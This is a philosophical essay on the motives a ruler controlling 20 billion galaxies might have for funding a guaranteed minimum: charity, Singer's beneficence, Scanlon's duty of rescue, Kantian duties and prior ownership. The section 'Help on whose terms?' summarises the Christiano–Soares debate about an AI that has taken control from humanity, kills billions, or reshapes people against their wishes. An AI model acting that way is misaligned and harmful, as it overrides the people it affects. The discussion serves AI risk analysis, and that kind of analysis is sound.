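A ruler with no moral doubts and no fear of anyone might still fund a guaranteed minimum because she is kind or thinks she ought to help. In their third reason, Bostrom and colleagues do not distinguish between a wish to be generous, a duty to be generous and a wish not to be a complete jerk.

These motives can lead to different decisions. Suppose somebody asks the ruler for one of her 20 billion galaxies to fund the floor. If she gives because she enjoys it, she may hand the galaxy over today and lose interest next century. If she has a duty to give, what she should do depends on what the duty requires and to whom she owes it, whether or not she enjoys giving. If she only wants to avoid being a jerk, she can do much less, since people can avoid contempt without being generous.

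The third reason also has to support a lasting guarantee, but someone can want to give without caring whether anyone will still be giving in a million years.

### How much the very rich give

Generosity is a reason only for people who want to be generous. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* estimates that the world's billionaires owned about $16 trillion in 2025. At a real return of 5%, they could give away $800 billion a year without reducing their capital. They give about $50 billion, or roughly 6% of that amount. In 2018, Bostrom and colleagues put the average giving rate of the ten richest Americans at about 10%, but they did not say what it was a percentage of, so the two figures may not be comparable.

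Forethought finds very little correlation between how rich people are and what proportion they give, and suspects that within rich countries the richest give proportionally less. It concludes that even vast wealth might not raise the share that people spend on others. But a guaranteed minimum doesn't require that share to rise. One part in 20 billion of billionaires' combined wealth is $800, and they already give about 60 million times that every year.

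But the total doesn't show how many billionaires give. If one in eight gave away half of this income and the rest gave nothing, the overall rate would still be about 6%. If a billionaire picked at random came to control the whole future and kept the same habits, there would be a seven in eight chance that she gave nothing.

Generous feelings may also change as people think about them. Forethought imagines someone buying a birthday present for a partner. After countless years of moral reflection, the buyer might conclude that a partner's interests deserve no more weight than a stranger's, and that the money should go elsewhere. Most people would buy the present anyway. A ruler might likewise keep funding a floor because she loved Earth, even if she could no longer justify it. If she acted on her conclusions instead, the floor would depend on whether impartial benevolence justified it.

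### Impartial beneficence

In late 1971, nine million refugees from East Bengal needed about £464 million to stay alive for a year, and the rest of the world had given about £65 million. Britain had given less than £15 million, while its share of the cost of developing the supersonic airliner Concorde had already passed £275 million. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries were wrong not to give far more.

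Singer's principle is that we ought to prevent bad things whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. A milder version applies only when we would give up nothing morally significant. If a child is drowning in a shallow pond, a passer-by should wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial beside a child's death. He thinks that neither distance nor the presence of other potential helpers weakens the duty. On this view, giving to famine relief isn't charity or generosity, because it is wrong not to give.

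If people were starving, a ruler who wanted every galaxy for her collection would have no defence against this argument, but a benevolent ruler might. Singer counts failing to promote a moral good as a sacrifice, and by the earlier estimate a galaxy could support 5 × 10^24 happy lives. If those lives matter as much as existing ones, they outweigh the needs of 8 billion people. Under the milder principle, she could justify herself even more easily, since she would only need to show that she would lose something morally significant.

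In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen argues that moral philosophers have largely overlooked this problem. They usually assume that utilitarianism requires the rich to help the poor. But if 10^16 people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving 100 million lives now. Any duty to people who are badly off now would then give way to duties to the far future. Mogensen also cites the economist Tyler Cowen, who suggests that utilitarians might even have to favour moving money from the poor to the rich, because the rich earn higher returns on it and growth compounds.

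Mogensen describes a simple economic model in which beneficence remains demanding even when no one is poor, because people in later generations could always benefit from what people consume now. Everyone within a generation is equally rich, savings earn 4% per period, and the chance of extinction in each period is 0.1%. If a given percentage increase in consumption is equally valuable however rich people are, each generation should save about 97.5% of what it produces.

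Samuel Scheffler proposed limiting such demands by letting people give extra weight to their own interests. Suppose the ruler gave the same extra weight to the interests of everyone now alive. She would have to count each living person as more than 600 trillion possible people to prefer the living to the galaxy's possible inhabitants. Mogensen objects that weights of this size are absurd in other cases. By his reasoning, someone who gave her own life that much weight could refuse a one in 78,000 risk of death even if accepting it would save all 8 billion people.

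The ruler might instead believe, as many people do, that there is no moral reason to create someone just because they would be happy, but a strong reason not to create someone who would suffer. The galaxy's possible inhabitants would then be no argument against the floor, although suffering elsewhere might be. Mogensen gives the example of infantile Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal illness that affects about one in 320,000 newborns in the United States. At that rate, more than 30 billion of 10^16 future people would have it. But preventing disease on that scale would hardly require every galaxy, so the ruler could probably do that and fund the floor as well.

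Singer's principle therefore protects the poor from a selfish ruler, but it may not protect them from a benevolent one who thinks that more happy lives are always better.

### Rescue at small cost

T. M. Scanlon defends a narrower duty in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), which is to save others from something terrible when this takes only a slight or moderate sacrifice. He thinks an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Objections to a rule have to come from individuals, so small losses to many people don't add up to one large objection. In his example, equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station should free him immediately, however many people are watching.

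Anyone starving on Earth would have a claim like Jones's. The ruler could help without giving up any of her own comfort, and people in other galaxies would each lose almost nothing. On the usual reading of Scanlon's theory, the people who would otherwise have lived in the galaxy have no objection either, because they will never exist if she gives it away.

Many people make a similar distinction between saving lives and creating them. A driver might, for example, be able to save a drowning child only by stopping and letting her cargo spoil. If the cargo is medicine that a hundred sick children need to survive, she should probably drive on. If it is fertility treatment that would lead to a hundred births, most people would want her to stop. A total utilitarian would object that a hundred lives are at stake either way.

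So whether a galaxy is a small sacrifice depends on whose loss counts:

| What counts as the cost | The cost of one galaxy |
|---|---|
| The ruler's own comfort | nothing |
| The share of her resources | one part in 20 billion |
| The largest loss to anyone who will exist anyway | too little to notice |
| Happy lives that nobody will live | 5 × 10^24 |

Rescue principles usually concern how much the rescuer sacrifices, so they support the floor on any of the first three measures. A ruler whose values are linear in resources would insist on the last measure.

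Small sacrifices can add up to a large one. Suppose the ruler has 20 billion galaxies and must grant any request for up to a billionth of what she has left. If people keep asking for one galaxy at a time, she will have given away 19 billion before a request exceeds that limit. A sensible duty of rescue would therefore take account of what she has already given.

Theron Pummer argues in *The Rules of Rescue* (2023) that a person can sometimes decline a rescue that requires a large sacrifice, but that if she does help, she shouldn't save one stranger when she could save several with no greater sacrifice. If the ruler were free to keep everything and decided to give away just one galaxy, she might therefore have to send it to a distant civilisation with more people in danger. But she can easily help the smaller group too, and if each rescue requires only a small sacrifice, she owes help to both.

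A duty of rescue also ends when people are safe. Feeding and housing everyone would take much less than one star's resources. Speakers of a minority language who want their own school aren't in danger, so the duty doesn't apply to them.

They might appeal to Scanlon's separate principle of helpfulness. Under this principle, it is wrong to withhold information out of mere indifference if it would save someone a great deal of effort on an important project and there is no good reason to withhold it. A school that uses a trillionth of a trillionth of the ruler's resources seems a similar case. The principle is close to epsilon-magnanimity, but it doesn't apply if the ruler has a good reason to refuse, and she may think that a few more happy lives are a good enough reason.

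### Kant and the freedom to choose whom to help

Immanuel Kant thought everyone has a duty to help others, but he did not base it on producing as much good as possible. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he describes a prosperous man who decides neither to harm people nor to help them. Kant argues that the man cannot want everyone to live like this, because he will sometimes need other people's help.

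Henry Sidgwick objected that a strong man might think he would do better in a world where nobody helped anybody. The ruler is an extreme case, because with 20 billion galaxies and machines to do all her work, she may never need a favour. Kant has another argument that doesn't depend on her needing help. He says that people matter in themselves, and that to treat them that way she must make their aims her own to some extent.

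Even so, this is what Kant calls an imperfect duty. It requires her to care about other people's happiness but leaves her some freedom to decide whom to help and how much. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says no rule can fix exactly how much a person should sacrifice, and he allows people to favour their parents over their neighbours.

This freedom makes a minimum hard to guarantee. Suppose there are ten rulers and 1,000 communities that need help. If each ruler picks 100 communities at random, every ruler has been generous, but about 350 communities get nothing. If the rulers all prefer the same appealing causes, more communities get nothing. None of those communities could complain that a particular ruler had wronged it, because every ruler was free to help someone else.

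But Kant was writing for people who couldn't help everyone. Karen Stohr argues, in *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid* (2011), that people may often decline to help but must never be indifferent to others, so they have to help when that is the only way to avoid indifference. A doctor with a full waiting room can turn a patient away without being indifferent to him. The ruler can't ignore 350 communities on the same grounds, since helping all of them would hardly affect her other plans. Her great wealth therefore removes much of her freedom to decline, unless she has a serious use for the resources.

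### Generosity and ordinary decency

Aristotle held that generosity depends on the spirit in which people give and on how much they give relative to what they have. By that second measure, giving away one galaxy out of 20 billion is barely generous, since it is the same share as $50 from a $1 trillion fortune.

The easier it is to help, the less praise helping deserves and the harder it is to excuse refusing. A trillionaire who could end world poverty for $50 would be appalling to refuse, and would deserve little praise for agreeing. Guaranteeing a minimum for values that need few resources is therefore more a matter of ordinary decency than of generosity. Bostrom and colleagues mention not being a jerk almost as an afterthought, but it may suit their proposal better than charity does, because it is a minimum standard of behavior and the proposal also sets a minimum.

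But standards of decency vary. Singer observed in 1972 that a society that considers a wealthy man very generous for giving 5% of his income to famine relief will think it absurd to ask for half. He argued that what people are likely to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. A ruler without equals might have nobody whose disapproval could embarrass her.

Appealing to decency also does little to answer someone who refuses for serious reasons. If the ruler turned down the request because she was bored or liked to see people beg, she would certainly be a jerk. But "jerk" would be the wrong word if she had thought carefully about the people who asked, and refused because she wanted the galaxy to support trillions of happy lives for each of them, even if she was making a terrible mistake.

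### Who can receive charity

Charity has to benefit someone. People can receive it, and so can animals capable of suffering or enjoyment. But some of the ideals and aesthetic projects on Bostrom and colleagues' list may benefit nobody. Forethought mentions nature and beauty as things that could be valuable without being good for anyone.

By supporting a value, the ruler would often help someone indirectly. She can pay to repair an old cathedral as a kindness to people who love it. Helping believers perform a ritual is kind even if they perform it because they think a god requires it and not because they enjoy it. Such reasons last only as long as the people do. Once nobody remembers a dead language, preserving its last texts is no longer a favour to anyone, except perhaps to people who died hoping that someone would preserve them.

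Kindness to wild animals may conflict with preserving a forest. A ruler who tried to protect every mouse from owls and every caterpillar from parasites would soon make the forest very different from the one people wanted to save.

Decency covers more of these values than charity does. In a 1983 essay on environmental ethics, the philosopher Thomas Hill describes a wealthy man who bought a house with a beautiful garden and a huge old avocado tree, cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. Hill doubts that the rights of plants best explain what is wrong with this. He asks what sort of person would do such a thing, and suggests that the man lacks humility and a sense of his place in nature. Kant similarly thought that needlessly destroying beautiful things in nature weakens feelings that support morality.

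A ruler who destroyed the last forest to gain a ten-billion-trillionth more energy might seem like Hill's neighbour. This criticism concerns her character, and the forest has no claim on her. If she used the energy to create people who were happy and loved, it would be much less clear that she lacked any virtue.

### Help on whose terms?

Even a ruler who wants to help may give people something they don't want. In 2023, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Nate Soares argued online about this problem in the case of an AI that had taken control from humanity and cared about weaker beings just enough to spend perhaps a trillionth of its resources on them.

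Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, but he thought it unreasonable to be almost sure that an AI would have no kindness at all. Humans are the only intelligent species we have observed, and he estimated that they would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on protecting what weaker creatures want. He also argued that the more varied a mind's preferences are, the more likely it is that at least a trillionth of them are kind.

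Soares agreed that people might well have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in exactly the right way, but he doubted that it would do so in that way. An AI might grant every wish, so that only the most careful people survived their own requests. It might satisfy a baby's present desires without letting the baby grow up. Soares said he might pay $5 to give all the fish in the world what they wanted, but not if the money could instead help them develop and learn the meaning of friendship. He thought that other people who met a young alien species would also be tempted to help it develop rather than give it what it wanted.

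A ruler may have a motive to interfere with a project that uses only a trillionth of her resources, because she could spend the same trillionth on a slightly different project that pleases her more. This matters for any guaranteed minimum, since needing few resources doesn't protect people from a ruler who would rather improve them than leave them alone.

Christiano replied that most people who were trying to help some creatures would stop if the creatures hated the help. They would ask what the creatures wanted and respect their independence, without needing to work out what the creatures would want after perfect reflection. He conceded that some utilitarians might, without reflection, help humans in ways most humans would consider as bad as murder, but he thought this unusual. Soares answered that the danger could come more gradually. The creatures might agree to every step and still end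 up somewhere they would have rejected at the start.

Soares came to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive and change them to suit itself, but he did not accept that it would probably treat them well. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which accompanies Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends his argument. Even people who want to conserve nature might remove its most painful parasites if they could. An AI with a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" might likewise change the people. It might hold humanity forever to the values of the 2020s, or count all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals.

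Human history offers some support to both men. Starting in the 19th century, governments and churches in the United States and Canada sent Indigenous children to boarding schools that forbade them to speak their own languages. Many of the people who ran the schools believed they were helping the children. But people have also learned to respect communities that refuse their help. India bars outsiders from visiting North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have made clear that they want no visitors. Neither case is strong evidence about nonhuman minds.

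Kant denied that forcing a gift on people is beneficence. He wrote that we can benefit others only according to their own idea of happiness, except when they are young children or cannot judge for themselves. A ruler who accepted this would let the recipients control their galaxy and refuse anything she offered. That rule would protect adults who can speak for themselves, but not babies or animals, and it would not stop someone from gradually persuading the adults.

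### Returning what belongs to others

So far we have assumed that the ruler owns the galaxies. If she has no right to them, giving one away is not charity. Singer quotes Thomas Aquinas, who taught that whatever people have beyond their needs belongs by natural right to the poor. Aquinas cites Ambrose, a fourth-century bishop: "The bread which you withhold belongs to the hungry." Kant similarly asked whether rich people's help to the poor deserved to be called beneficence if their wealth came from unjust government.

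A giver's claim to own galaxies seems more doubtful than a claim to own bread, because nobody made the galaxies. John Locke argued in 1689 that people can come to own unclaimed natural resources by working on them, provided that they leave enough, and as good, for everyone else. A ruler who took every galaxy within reach would not meet that condition, because none would be left for others. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, though its drafters were thinking of the Moon and planets.

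If everyone now alive had an equal claim, each person would own two and a half galaxies. A ruler who took every galaxy and gave one back for everyone else to share would return a 20-billionth of what she took. Nobody would call that generous, or even adequate. Prior ownership is therefore an argument for giving back much more than epsilon-magnanimity would.

She might reply that whoever first reaches a galaxy owns it, or that the galaxies belong equally to future people and she is looking after them. The first reply assumes a theory of property that people without spacecraft have little reason to accept. The second is stronger, but a trustee for future generations should not be the only judge of what those generations are owed. Neither reply changes the case of a forest, which would own nothing under most theories of property anyway.

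### From a gift to a guarantee

People can depend on a gift only while the giver keeps giving. They have a guarantee only if they have a right to insist on the help. A ruler's wish to be generous doesn't give them that right, and neither does a duty that leaves her free to help someone else instead.

A duty of rescue differs from charity because the person in danger has a claim on anyone who could easily save her. France and Germany already enforce such claims by making it a crime to leave someone in danger when one could help safely. A law that required rulers to prevent starvation would apply the same principle on a larger scale.

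The duty can also secure the whole floor when many people could help but some don't. Singer considers the argument that nobody need give more than £5 to the refugees, since £5 from everyone in similar circumstances would be enough. He replies that this would follow only if everyone actually gave. Suppose ten rulers each promise to provide a tenth of a floor, and three break their promise. If each owes only her own tenth, people get 70% of what they need. On Singer's view, the other seven must make up the difference, and a single willing ruler would have to provide the whole floor, but nobody has to give more once the need is met.

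Charity can therefore ground a guarantee of food, shelter and medical care for people in danger, and probably protection from severe suffering for animals. It could also cover people not yet born, since they will have the same claim once they exist and need help. But it would not cover most of the other things on Bostrom and colleagues' list. A ruler with a linear value would also still deny that the sacrifice was small.

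A generous ruler could go further and give the people of Earth ownership of the galaxy and the means to defend it. They would then no longer depend on her kindness, and anyone who took it back would be stealing. She could not do quite the same for a forest or a dead language. She would have to leave their share to trustees and hope that later trustees still saw a point in preserving things that might benefit nobody.
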